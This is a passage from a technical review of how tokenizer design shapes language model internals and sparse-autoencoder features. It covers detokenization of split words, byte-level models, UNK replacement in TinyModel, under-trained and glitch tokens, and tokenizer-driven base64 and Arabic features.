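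Altıntaş and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the word "dogs". If the tokenizer splits it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog", but it has to combine the two tokens. If "dogs" is one token, a single vector has to represent both the animal and the plural. A study by Lesci and colleagues, cited in *TokEval* (Meister, 2026), found that giving a string one token instead of two raised the probability the model assigned to it by up to 17 times.

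Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, tested which of these changes matters most. They started from a byte-level model with 1.7 billion parameters and simulated the effects of a larger vocabulary one at a time. Adding 70 million embedding parameters, about as many as a vocabulary of 35,000 tokens would need, improved predictions only slightly, though the gain was larger in a model with 68 million parameters. Training the model on four times as much text per step for the first 50,000 steps helped much more, as did marking where a subword tokenizer would split the text.

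Token boundaries help partly because they carry information about the text that follows. Suppose " table" and " tablet" are both in the vocabulary. A model that receives the token " table" can rule out "tablet", which would have been a single token. A byte-level model that has received the same letters can't, so any feature it has for "table" must either activate before the word is certain or activate only after the next byte.

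### One word under three vocabularies

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama 2's tokenizer splits into four pieces, none of which means "north" or "east". The table compares this split with how the word is represented in a larger vocabulary that contains it and in a vocabulary of bytes.

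| Vocabulary | Input to the model | Tokens | Earliest place for a whole-word feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with an entry for the word | " northeastern" | 1 | In the embedding, before the first layer |
| Llama 2, 32,000 tokens | " n", "ort", "he", "astern" | 4 | At "astern", after the first layer's attention |
| Bytes, 256 values | a space and 12 letters | 13 | At the last "n", after the first layer's attention |

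These are the earliest places that the architecture allows. The embedding of "astern" is the same whatever comes before it, and only attention can bring in information from the other pieces. A dictionary for the first layer's input, like the layer-0 dictionary for GPT-2, can therefore contain features for whole words only if those words are in the vocabulary. A model may need several layers to combine the pieces.

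The total number of entries can also be misleading, because most of them may be for languages other than the one being processed. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens Qwen3's tokenizer needs for the same sentences in 111 languages. Odia, a language of eastern India, takes about ten times as many tokens as English, although it uses a similar number of characters. Hindi takes more than four times as many. On Odia text, Qwen3 therefore works more like a model with a very small vocabulary. Features for common Odia words could appear only after several layers, even if those for common English words are already present in the embeddings.

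### How models put split words back together

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether a model distinguishes real words from meaningless ones. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits, and made fake words by shuffling the pieces while keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. A simple classifier using only the activation at the last piece distinguished the two groups with 89% accuracy in layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter model. At the second-to-last piece, where the word is still incomplete, accuracy was only 61%. The classifier therefore seems to depend on the completed word, not just on pieces that often occur together.

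Kaplan and colleagues then took words that have their own token and split them into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they looked for the vocabulary entry whose embedding was closest to the activation at the last piece. In layer 15, the best layer, this entry was the original word more than 80% of the time. For 93.2% of the words, it was the original in at least one layer. When they introduced typos instead, the figure for the best layer fell to about 40%.

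Words that never had their own token need a different test because they have no embedding to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues took the activation at the word's last piece, inserted it into a new prompt as if it were an input token, and asked the model to repeat the word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, it failed with activations from every layer. Some of these words may have no single representation in the model, or the model may be unable to read such a representation from this kind of prompt.

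Feucht and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from activations, to identify the current token and its neighbours. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply within the first layers at the last piece of a multi-token word or name, but not at other tokens. As the model forms a representation of "northeastern", for example, it seems to overwrite the record of the last piece, "astern", and the pieces before it.

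If so, a dictionary trained after these layers should have fewer features for "astern" and more for the words that end in it. The vocabulary would then affect how long single-token features last. A token that is a complete word could keep its own feature well into the model, while a token that is usually a fragment would lose it early. Feucht and colleagues didn't train any dictionaries, so this remains a prediction.

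They used the erasure effect to list the sequences that a model seems to handle as units. In Wikipedia articles, 44.9% of the sequences they found for Llama 2 were multi-token words or names. For Llama 3, whose vocabulary is four times as large, the share was 5%, and the list included phrases such as "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". This would fit the idea that a larger vocabulary leaves the early layers fewer words to assemble, so they combine words into phrases instead. But the two models also differ in their training, and the method found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the text, so the contrast is only suggestive.

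### Where the assembly happens

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process to particular parts of Llama 2. They also split single-token words artificially, and measured success as the cosine similarity between the activation at the last piece and the activation for the intact word, near the end of the model. Some splits work much better than others:

| Split | Word | Similarity to the intact word |
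|---|---|---|
| "fo" + "lder" | folder | 0.94 |
| "po" + "or" | poor | 0.91 |
| "fo" + "od" | food | 0.51 |
| "err" + "or" | error | 0.48 |

"Poor" and "error" share their second piece, so any difference at "or" must come from what attention brings in from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied one component's output from the run with the successful split into the run with the failed split, and measured how far this moved the result towards the successful word. Over 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap. In pairs that share their first piece, like "folder" and "food", copying the same attention output closed only 1%, while copying that layer's MLP output closed 53%. Apparently, attention brings in information about the first piece and the MLP combines it with the second.

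Attention routinely passes information between words, so Busigin and Pinter ran the same test on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". The test closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure.

In twelve models from eight families, detokenization took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2. Features for whole words may therefore form later in GPT-2 than in Llama, even when both tokenizers split a word the same way.

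A split that makes sense to a person doesn't always work for the model. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into " ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 made nearly the same predictions as for the intact word. When they split it into " advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The tokenizer would normally produce neither split, so the experiment shows how the model handles unfamiliar input. It may handle splits that appeared in its training data more reliably.

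A model can assemble a longer word in stages. In an example from Mehta and colleagues, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The model can repeat "Lay" from the first-layer activation at "ay", and "Layla" from the fifth-layer activation at "la". The researchers found similar steps in several languages. A dictionary trained on an early layer might therefore contain a feature for "Lay" that reflects neither a vocabulary entry nor a word in the text.

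### Reading one character at a time

An extreme way to take away whole-word tokens is to give an ordinary model its input letter by letter. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, did this with three models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. At every layer, they compared the activation at each character with the embedding table and listed the five closest entries. The recovery score is the share of the question's normal tokens that turn up anywhere in these lists. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the results were:

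| Model | Accuracy with normal tokens | Change with single characters | Highest recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | −3.5 points | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | −2.3 points | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | −35.8 points | 69.9% |

Across all four sets, the highest scores ranged from 51.1% to 96.8%, so all three models rebuild many of their usual tokens from letters. But the score is a poor predictor of how much accuracy a model loses. On ARC-Easy, Qwen recovers the fewest tokens and loses the least accuracy. Yang and colleagues argue that recovery in the early layers matters more, and that within a model family, models with more early recovery lose less accuracy. Model size also affects the loss. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 24.5 points on ARC-Easy.

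Yang and colleagues tested whether the models need the recovered tokens by removing them. At every layer from a chosen one to the last, they took the activations at each token's characters and subtracted the part that points towards that token's output vector. Accuracy fell substantially when they started in the early layers but hardly at all when they started in the late ones. Starting early also means changing more layers, so part of the difference may come from the amount removed.

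In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Yang and colleagues blocked attention between characters of the same token in only the first five layers. Recovery scores fell for every model and question set, which fits Busigin and Pinter's finding that early attention gathers the pieces.

The experiment also shows that a tokenizer can have a lasting influence. The models partly reconstructed entries from the vocabulary they had learned to work with, even when the input no longer contained those entries. The score only covers vocabulary entries, so it can't detect any other units. Models trained on bytes could show whether similar units form without a subword tokenizer.

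### Models trained on bytes

In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models with a vocabulary of 256 byte values and compared them with models that use 49,152 subword tokens. They had a byte model with about a billion parameters copy strings of several English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions, mostly near the ends of words, and the model attended to the same position while writing several letters in a row. It had apparently learned to collect information about a stretch of text in one place, much as the subword models do at the last token of a word.

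If those positions summarize the text around them, some layers should be able to work without the individual bytes. Wang, Luo and colleagues grouped the bytes into short spans, averaged the activations within each span, and ran some of the layers on the averages alone. This made the sequence about four times shorter. Performance stayed close to normal without retraining when 7 of the 28 layers (21 to 27) ran this way. The same procedure damaged the subword model almost wherever they applied it, perhaps because a subword token already stands for several bytes, so averaging a few tokens may mix separate words.

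The byte models had ways to combine bytes besides attention. Their input included extra embeddings for short sequences of bytes, so a vector could carry information about a whole group of letters before the first layer. Some of their layers also combined up to 16 neighbouring positions directly, compared with 4 in the subword models. The results show that a model can develop something like its own segmentation without a subword tokenizer, but they don't show that attention alone would produce it. The positions need not match word boundaries, so a feature dictionary for such a model could contain features for units that aren't in any tokenizer's vocabulary or English dictionary.

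Altıntaş and colleagues cite a study by Dang and colleagues that compared ByT5 and mT5, two models with the same architecture and training data. ByT5 reads bytes, while mT5 has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens. ByT5 needed more layers to encode information about word forms, such as endings that mark the plural. One would expect this if a byte-level model has to use its first layers to assemble bytes into words.

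### What the controlled comparisons measured

Most other comparisons look at what models do, and not at their internal representations. Altıntaş and colleagues tested their 14 models on simple questions that they then altered with typos, missing accents, unusual keyboards and similar changes. They measured the share of its original accuracy that each model lost:

| Tokenizer | Tokens in vocabulary | Average loss of accuracy |
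|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | 259 | 22% |
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 17% |
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,000 | 26% |
| XGLM | about 256,000 | 22% |
| Gemma 2 | about 256,000 | 26% |

Vocabulary size doesn't explain the order. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster did best because it splits a word in much the same way regardless of capitalization or a preceding space, although its model was also less accurate on the unaltered questions. The 14 tokenizers differ in their algorithms, languages and punctuation rules as well as size, so comparing their models doesn't isolate the effect of size.

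Lopardo and colleagues tested the same models on standard benchmarks. Models with larger vocabularies tended to score better, but the correlation was significant only for Italian, one of the five languages tested. Three models with vocabularies of about 256,000 tokens each were spread across the ranking. Larger vocabularies also added as many as a billion parameters, so even a clear correlation would have been hard to interpret.

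TokEval can't show the effect of vocabulary size either, because Meister deliberately kept size fixed. The study covers 46 tokenizer configurations, 44 of them newly trained with vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and a model of roughly 1.3 billion parameters for each configuration. The tokenizers differ in their algorithm, their training text and the rules for where they may split text. Models predicted text better when their tokenizer used its vocabulary entries more evenly, with a correlation of magnitude 0.80 for the languages in the training data. Two vocabularies of the same size can therefore lead to measurably different models.

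Meister's measure of prediction is bits per byte, the number of bits a model needs to encode a text divided by the text's length in bytes. Many researchers use it because it seems to put all tokenizers on an equal footing. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, show that it doesn't. An untrained model that considers all tokens equally likely needs log₂ V bits for each token, where V is the size of the vocabulary:

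- With 256 byte values, that is 8 bits per token and 8 bits per byte.
- With Llama 3's 128,000 tokens, it is about 17 bits per token. Gigant and colleagues measured 4.75 bytes per token for this tokenizer on English web text, so the result is 17 / 4.75, or about 3.6 bits per byte.

Neither model has learned anything, but the second scores more than twice as well. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that untrained models score best on English text with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. This bias matters less as models learn, but a small difference in bits per byte between models with different vocabulary sizes is still weak evidence that one has learned more.

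### A small vocabulary for simple stories

Finke and colleagues provide the most direct test of a very small vocabulary. They trained the same architecture on their simple stories twice, once with their own 4,096-token vocabulary and once with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. A GPT model then graded 200 stories from each out of 100. Stories from the small-vocabulary model scored 26.7 points higher for coherence and 27.5 points higher for quality.

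The model with the small vocabulary has 35 million parameters, and the other has 65 million because its vocabulary tables are larger. The smaller model did better with little more than half the parameters, which makes the result more impressive for its efficiency. But the difference in size also means that the comparison changes more than how the text is split into tokens. Almost half of the larger model's parameters depend on the vocabulary, and many of GPT-2's entries, such as fragments of code and web addresses, probably never occur in a simple story.

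The tokenizers also differ in how they were built. Finke and colleagues built their WordPiece vocabulary from their own stories, starting with common prefixes and suffixes from those stories, while GPT-2's BPE vocabulary comes from general web text. The advantage could therefore come from the smaller vocabulary, the better match to the text or the built-in prefixes and suffixes. A fairer test of size would compare vocabularies of 4,096 and 50,257 entries built with the same algorithm from the same stories.

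Finke and colleagues also examined which current token most strongly promotes which next token through the MLP in two one-layer models. The models differed in their training stories and weren't a test of the tokenizer. In both, many of the strongest links joined pieces of one word, such as "decor" and "ations". A small model evidently uses some of its strongest weights to finish words that the tokenizer has split. A feature found in such a model could reflect this task, which wouldn't arise for "decorations" in a model with a token for the whole word.

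### The missing comparison of dictionaries

No published study appears to train sparse autoencoders on models that differ only in their tokenizers. The closest evidence comes from dictionaries for a single model, GPT-2. Cho and colleagues compared the directions of its single-token features in neighbouring layers and found an overlap of only 0.26 between layers 0 and 1, but above 0.9 between later layers. The low overlap between layers 0 and 1 fits the idea that the first layer turns token vectors into something else, but a model with a vocabulary of any size might show it.

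Lopardo and colleagues have trained a series of models, VISTA, that would allow a proper test. The vocabulary grows from 8,192 to 114,688 tokens across the series, while the algorithm, training text and layers stay the same. A researcher could take the English models with 350 million parameters and vocabularies of 8,192 and 98,304 tokens, train dictionaries on every layer of both, and follow words that are one token in the larger vocabulary but several in the smaller. If detokenization works as the evidence suggests, the large-vocabulary model should have a feature for such a word from the first layer, and the small-vocabulary model should have one a few layers later, at the word's last token. If the feature never appears in the small-vocabulary model, it probably depends on the word having its own token.

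The researcher would have to match the dictionaries carefully. A dictionary with 16,384 features has two features for every token in the smaller vocabulary, but only one for every six tokens in the larger. A fixed number of activations would also cover less text in the model with the small vocabulary, because each token is shorter. A rare word could then be missing from that model's dictionary simply because the autoencoder was trained on fewer examples of it.

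## What happens to features when rare tokens are merged or left untrained?

GPT-2's vocabulary has single entries for " phosphate", " Trotsky" and " Pharmaceutical", which are useful for web text but almost useless for children's stories. Someone training a small story model with this vocabulary can replace the rare tokens with a single unknown token (UNK), but then different words become identical to the model and no feature dictionary can separate them. The other option is to keep the rare tokens, but the model will hardly learn them, so their vectors will have little to do with what the words mean.

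Before subword tokens, translation models that read whole words used UNK for every word outside their vocabularies. A few small research models still use it.

### How TinyModel prepares its text

TinyModel is a language model with 4 layers and 44 million parameters, built for interpretability research and trained on a second version of the TinyStories data. Nabeshima's code repository for the model, *tinymodel*, provides sparse autoencoders for its attention outputs and transcoders for its MLPs. A transcoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so its features describe what the MLP computes.

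The code prepares each story in five steps:

1. It discards the story if it contains any of the characters â, €, « or ».
2. It converts the text to ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation, and removes surplus spaces and line breaks.
3. It splits the text with the tokenizer of GPT-Neo, which has the same vocabulary as GPT-2. (The documentation names GPT-NeoX's tokenizer instead, but the code loads the one released with TinyStories.)
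4. It keeps the 10,000 most frequent tokens and replaces every other token with UNK.
5. It adds a marker to the start of the story.

The first two steps already affect which features can exist. Finke and colleagues found that stray non-ASCII characters accounted for 6% to 10% of the strongest links between tokens in a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, and they suspect an encoding error in the data. A dictionary for such a model could contain features for broken quotation marks, but TinyModel's cleaning should prevent that. The cleaning also rules out a feature like the one for Arabic script, because the conversion to ASCII rewrites Arabic in Latin letters.

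The fourth step saves many parameters. Each token has a vector of 768 numbers in the embedding table and another in the output layer, so the vectors for 10,000 tokens take up 15.4 million parameters, about a third of the model. With all 50,257 tokens, they would take up 77 million, and the whole model would have about 106 million.

In a code comment, Nabeshima estimates that 1% to 6% of stories contain at least one UNK and notes that each of the other tokens occurs at least 100 times in the training data. TinyStories texts average 175 words, so one UNK per affected story would mean one for every 3,000 to 17,500 words. In a training set of a million stories, UNK would occur at least 10,000 times, more often than many of the tokens that kept their own vocabulary entries. If common tokens are more likely to get their own features, as Dooms and Wilhelm argue, then UNK is more likely to get one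 than many real words are.

### One vector for all rare tokens

Suppose that " runway" and " phosphate" are both outside the 10,000, and that one story contains "Ben looked at the runway" where another, identical up to that point, has "Ben looked at the phosphate". Let r be the replacement step, which leaves common tokens alone and turns all others into UNK. The activation at position t depends only on the tokens up to t:

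- aₜ = F(r(w₁), r(w₂), …, r(wₜ))

Here F is everything the model computes up to the chosen layer. The earlier tokens are the same in both stories, and r turns both final words into UNK, so aₜ is the same vector in both. A sparse autoencoder calculates feature strengths from aₜ alone, so every feature has the same strength in both stories. A wider dictionary or more training can't change this. The same holds for transcoders, which also take only what the model has computed as input.

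The activations at UNK can still differ when the preceding text differs. "A boy named" suggests that UNK is a name, and "ate a bowl of" suggests that it is food. A dictionary could therefore have separate features for UNK as a name and UNK as food. These features would reflect the kind of word the preceding text suggests, so they would be just as active if UNK had replaced an absurd word.

Later text can also provide information about the missing word. If the text continues "The UNK flapped its wings", the model can infer at "flapped" that UNK probably refers to a bird. A feature for birds might then be active on "flapped" or "wings" and on later occurrences of UNK, but not on the first. Stories with two unusual names are harder because both names become UNK, and the model can tell the characters apart only from context.

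### One probability for all rare tokens

During training, the model has to predict UNK whenever any of the replaced tokens comes next. It does best by giving UNK the sum of their probabilities:

- P(UNK | context) = Σ P(w | context), over all replaced tokens w

In an invented example, a story has just reached "a girl named". The next word is "Lily" 35% of the time, "Mia" 25% of the time, and one of a hundred rare names for the rest, each equally often. Two models that have learned these frequencies perfectly would make the following predictions:

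| Next token | Model with all tokens | Model with UNK |
|---|---|---|
| Lily | 35% | 35% |
| Mia | 25% | 25% |
| Each of the 100 rare names | 0.4% | no entry |
| UNK | no entry | 40% |

The first model's top prediction is "Lily". The second model's is UNK, although "Lily" is almost 90 times as likely as any one of the names that UNK stands for. The second model also has a lower loss, 1.6 bits compared with 4.2, but only because it doesn't have to predict which of the hundred names comes next in the 40% of cases where one of them does. The difference is 0.4 × log₂ 100, or about 2.7 bits. In TinyModel the effect must be far smaller on average because UNK is so rare, but it could be large in the few contexts that often precede rare names.

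The sum also limits what researchers can learn from a feature's effect on the output. A feature that promotes rare names and one that promotes rare foods would both raise the logit of UNK, so the two could look the same in a list of the tokens each makes more likely.

### Why an UNK feature can look like a mixture of concepts

TinyModel's own software turns token IDs back into text, so it should print "[UNK]" wherever a token was replaced. Other tools may highlight the words in the original stories on which a feature is active. With such a tool, the top examples for a feature that responds only to the UNK token might be "runway", "phosphate", a surname and the middle of a dinosaur's name. A researcher might mistake this single-token feature for one that responds to several unrelated concepts, and blame superposition or a dictionary that is too narrow.

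An automated label could make the mistake harder to notice. Given those examples, a labelling model might produce the label "uncommon words", which would get a high explanation score because it correctly predicts activity on other uncommon words. But the label would suggest that the language model detects rarity, when the preprocessing selected the words by frequency and replaced them all with the same token. Displaying the examples exactly as the language model received them would make the error obvious.

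The highlighted text may also be only part of a word, because the code replaces tokens, not words. Suppose the tokenizer splits an invented name, "Zorblax", into " Z", "orb" and "lax", and only "orb" is outside the 10,000. The model then receives " Z", UNK and "lax". It can still combine these pieces at "lax", but the result would be the same for any name that differs only in a rare middle piece.

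As a result, the model can lose a real word but still receive a made-up one. "Phosphate" is common enough on the web to have its own entry, so the model loses the whole word if stories seldom use it. A name missing from the tokenizer's training text has no entry, but the model receives it intact if its pieces are all common in stories. Splitting a rare token into smaller tokens from the 10,000 would avoid most of these losses but make texts slightly longer.

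### What the original TinyStories models did

Sources give the vocabulary size of the original TinyStories models as either 10,000 or 50,257 tokens. *TinyStories* gives the lower figure but doesn't explain what happened to the other tokens. Nabeshima guesses in a code comment that they were dropped from the text. Finke and colleagues give the higher figure and list 68 million total parameters for one of the models, which has four layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

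Judging by its parameter count, the released model almost certainly has a row in the table for every token in the full vocabulary. Four standard layers of that width have about 28.3 million parameters. One table of 50,257 tokens, shared between input and output, adds 38.6 million, bringing the total to 66.9 million. Position vectors could account for most of the rest. With a shared table of 10,000 tokens, the total would be only 36 million, or 43.7 million with two separate tables of that size.

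This doesn't contradict the other two accounts. The training text could have contained only 10,000 different tokens while the table kept rows for all 50,257. In that case, about 40,000 rows, with 31 million parameters between them, never served as input. The possible treatments would have different effects on features:

| Treatment of a rare token | What the model receives | What it learns to predict |
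|---|---|---|
| Replace it with UNK | One well-trained vector, shared by all rare tokens | The summed probability of all rare tokens |
| Drop it from the text | Nothing, so there is no activation at that point | The word after the gap |
| Keep it | The token's own vector, barely trained | A separate, very small probability |

Dropping tokens would turn "Ben looked at the runway and smiled" into "Ben looked at the and smiled". The model would then learn that "and" sometimes follows "the", and a feature active on "the" might reflect the gap in the data. If the model later received the full sentence, it would use an embedding row for "runway" that had never been an input in training. Checking for this requires knowing what untrained rows look like, which researchers have worked out for larger models.

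### Tokens that a model has barely seen

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, studied a set of strange entries in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and GPT-3 share, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitrome" and "EStreamFrame". When they asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat one of these tokens, it often produced an unrelated string such as "newcom" or "slaught". They also tested three smaller models by showing three examples of a string followed by its copy, and then a new string to copy:

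| Model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The models copied random letters and digits far more reliably than the anomalous tokens, so strangeness alone can't explain the failures. Random strings consist of several tokens that are each common in the training data, whereas an anomalous token is a single vocabulary entry that may never have appeared in it.

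Such entries exist because developers build the tokenizer and train the model in separate steps, sometimes on different text. Commenters on the original post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*, traced several of the tokens to users of a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. The tokenizer's data probably included so many of these comments that the usernames became tokens, and a filter probably removed the comments from the model's training text later.

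BPE also produces rare entries without any such mismatch, because it keeps the intermediate strings from its merges in the vocabulary. For example, " SolidGoldMagikarp" contains "GoldMagikarp", and "embedreportprint" contains "reportprint". If an intermediate string almost never appears outside the longer token, the model almost never receives it as a token, even when the longer token is common.

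### What happens to their vectors

If a token never appears in the training text, training affects its input and output weights differently. The model looks up a token's row in the input embedding table only when the token occurs, so this token's row gets no training signal. The row keeps its random starting values, or shrinks towards zero if training uses weight decay.

The output layer, by contrast, gives every token a probability at every position. If z is the model's final vector at some position and u is the output vector of a token, the gradient of the loss with respect to u is:

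- (p − y) × z

Here p is the probability the model gave the token, and y is 1 if the token came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, y is always 0, so every training step moves u slightly in the direction of −z. All missing tokens have similarly tiny probabilities, so they get nearly the same updates. Their output vectors end up pointing in much the same direction, which reflects the average of the model's final vectors and contains no information about the tokens themselves.

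GPT-2 uses the same table for input and output, so these pushes also change the input vectors. This may be why Rumbelow and Watkins found the anomalous tokens at unusual distances from the centre of the embedding table. In GPT-2 small, they are among the tokens closest to the centre, at a distance of about 1.5 compared with an average of 3.4. In GPT-2 XL, they are among the furthest, at 3.3 compared with an average of 1.8. Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that these tokens may have stayed close to their starting values, and that those values may have differed between the models.

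According to a commenter on the original post, GPT-J has separate tables for input and output embeddings. Its anomalous tokens lie about 0.06 from the centre, while the average token lies 1.0 away, so any two anomalous tokens are at most about 0.12 apart. They would be almost identical inputs to a dictionary trained on the embeddings, much as if the developers had replaced them all with UNK. They may become less similar inside the model, because GPT-J rescales activations before using them, which could magnify small differences.

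These vectors can also mislead researchers who name a direction after the nearest token. Rumbelow and Watkins noticed that the same anomalous tokens appear among the nearest neighbours of almost any token in the models they examined. A feature whose closest embedding is " SolidGoldMagikarp" may therefore be unrelated to that string.

### Finding them automatically

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, used these patterns to detect under-trained tokens. Their method starts with tokens that are certain to be untrained, looks for others with similar vectors, and checks those candidates by asking the model to repeat them. They typically found that 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary was severely under-trained, which is 128 to 1,280 tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000.

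*MUTANT* (2025), which describes a tokenizer for Indian languages, looked for undertrained tokens in two versions of a one-billion-parameter model. Their tokenizers learned from the same text and shared the first 90% of their vocabularies. One filled the last 10% with more word pieces, as BPE normally does, and the other with sequences of several words. The researchers added dummy tokens that never occurred in training, averaged their vectors, and searched for other tokens with vectors close to that average. The version with multi-word tokens had far fewer of these. The last merges in BPE therefore seem to create many tokens that the model hardly uses, so a larger vocabulary doesn't necessarily give a model more usable tokens.

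The same search would help settle the question about TinyStories. If about 40,000 of the model's rows point in nearly the same direction, the rare tokens were probably missing from its training text.

### Tokens that fail for other reasons

In October 2026, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested every vocabulary entry in ten current models. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and classed it as a "glitch token" if the model failed at any of the three. The table shows five of the models:

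| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Fail to repeat | Fail at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 9.6% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,256 | 9.1% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 128,256 | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 262,144 | 8.3% | 13.8% |

Even the repetition failures are many times more common than the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo found. Most of the tokens that models fail to repeat probably occurred in training. The two Llama models share a vocabulary, but the smaller one fails on 6,000 more tokens, so a model's general ability must also matter. Rumbelow and Watkins had already found a milder version of the problem. They considered only 133 of the 374 tokens they collected truly anomalous. Most of the others were fragments such as "heastern", which the GPT-3 models could repeat in some circumstances but not reliably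 in isolation.

Tang and colleagues repaired 85% of the failures without changing the models. For each token, they searched for the best sequence of ordinary tokens that spells the same text and used that instead. Undoing the last merge repaired only 38% to 44% of the failures in the three models where they tried it. The repair also lowered the models' loss on the next 32 tokens by 3.8% on average, so a poorly learned token can affect activations at later positions too.

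For many of these strings, the model can build a usable representation from the pieces but not from the single token. This reverses the usual advantage of having a token for a whole word. A dictionary might contain a feature for the word that is active only when the tokenizer splits the word. To test this, a researcher could run the text through one of the ten models with the word split and unsplit, then compare the features active at the end of the word.

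### Why Anthropic left rare tokens out of its plots

Bricken and colleagues plotted how much each feature raises or lowers the logit of every token in the vocabulary. For the Arabic feature, most tokens form a large peak around zero, and tokens for Arabic characters form a small second peak to the right. They excluded vocabulary entries that are extremely rare or never used, which they compared to the anomalous tokens Rumbelow and Watkins found.

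The exclusion makes sense because untrained output vectors share a direction. A feature's effect on a token depends on the angle between the feature's direction and the token's output vector. If 250 untrained tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 point in almost the same direction, any feature aligned with that direction will appear to promote all 250. In the plot, this would look like a second peak, similar to the one for Arabic, and a researcher might look for what the 250 tokens have in common.

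The apparent effect would also barely change the model's predictions. If an untrained token has a probability of one in a million, raising its logit by 2 makes it about seven times as likely, which is still less than one in 100,000. Bricken and colleagues similarly point out that a feature's effect on implausible tokens in general may not matter, because other parts of the network already suppress them.

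Excluding UNK would be a mistake in a model like TinyModel. UNK stands for rare tokens, but it occurs often enough in training to get a meaningful output vector, and it may be the most likely next token in some contexts. A feature that promotes UNK can therefore have a real effect on the model's predictions, though the plot can't show which of the replaced words the feature helps to predict.

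## Which features come from where the tokenizer cuts the text?

A tokenizer follows fixed rules, so how one token ends limits how the next can begin. A model can use these limits to predict tokens even in random text, and a sparse autoencoder may then find features that reflect them. The clearest example comes from the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues and involves base64 text. Base64 represents binary data, such as an image attached to an email, with 64 ordinary characters: the 52 upper- and lower-case letters, the ten digits, "+" and "/".

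### One base64 feature becomes three

In the dictionary with 512 features, a single feature seems to be active on every token of base64 strings. In the dictionary with 4,096 features, three features divide these tokens between them. One is more active on letters, another on digits, and the third is active on only some strings, with no obvious pattern at first sight. All three make typical base64 tokens such as "zf", "mF" and "Gp" more likely. The dictionary with 16,384 features has many more base64 features.

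The digit feature promotes largely the same tokens as the letter feature, but it promotes digits much less. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer. For example, the vocabulary has an entry for "89", so the tokenizer cuts the random string "Bq89mp" into "Bq", "89" and "mp", never into "Bq", "8", "9" and "mp". If the model receives "8" as a separate token, the next character is unlikely to be a digit, because the tokenizer would have joined the two.

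The table shows the effect for a random base64 string and a simplified tokenizer that always joins neighbouring digits:

| Next character | Chance without knowing the cuts | Chance after a token that is a single digit |
|---|---|---|
| A digit | 10/64 = 15.6% | 0% |
| A letter | 52/64 = 81.3% | 52/54 = 96.3% |
| "+" or "/" | 2/64 = 3.1% | 2/54 = 3.7% |

Although the characters are random, the cut reduces the model's uncertainty about the next one by log₂(64/54), or about 0.25 bits. Real tokenizers are less consistent and might split a run of three digits into a single digit and a pair, so one digit token can still follow another.

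If this explanation is right, a dictionary for Gemma 2 could have a feature for digits in base64, but that feature should not make further digits less likely. Gemma 2 gives every digit its own token, so a single digit doesn't indicate whether another follows.

The third feature has a different origin. Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responds strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. When they decoded the strings on which each of the three features is most active, only the third feature's strings contained stretches of readable ASCII text.

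Encoded ASCII text looks different from other base64. The encoding turns every three bytes into four characters, so the word "cat" becomes "Y2F0". An ASCII byte always starts with a zero bit, so the first of the four characters can only be a capital letter or one of the letters a to f. An encoded image has no such restriction. The model may have learned this rule or just some common fragments, but either way the difference is in the data and would exist under any tokenizer. Widening the dictionary therefore produced one feature that depends on the tokenizer and another that reflects a real distinction in the data, though both were equally puzzling until someone decoded the strings.

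### Characters cut in half

The same model's Arabic features also depend on where the tokenizer cuts the text. One responds to the first token of a split character, and the main one responds to the last. In UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, the letter ث is D8 followed by AB. Of the 28 letters of the Arabic alphabet, 19 start with the byte D8 and the other nine start with D9. This division comes from how the Unicode standard numbers characters and has no meaning in Arabic.

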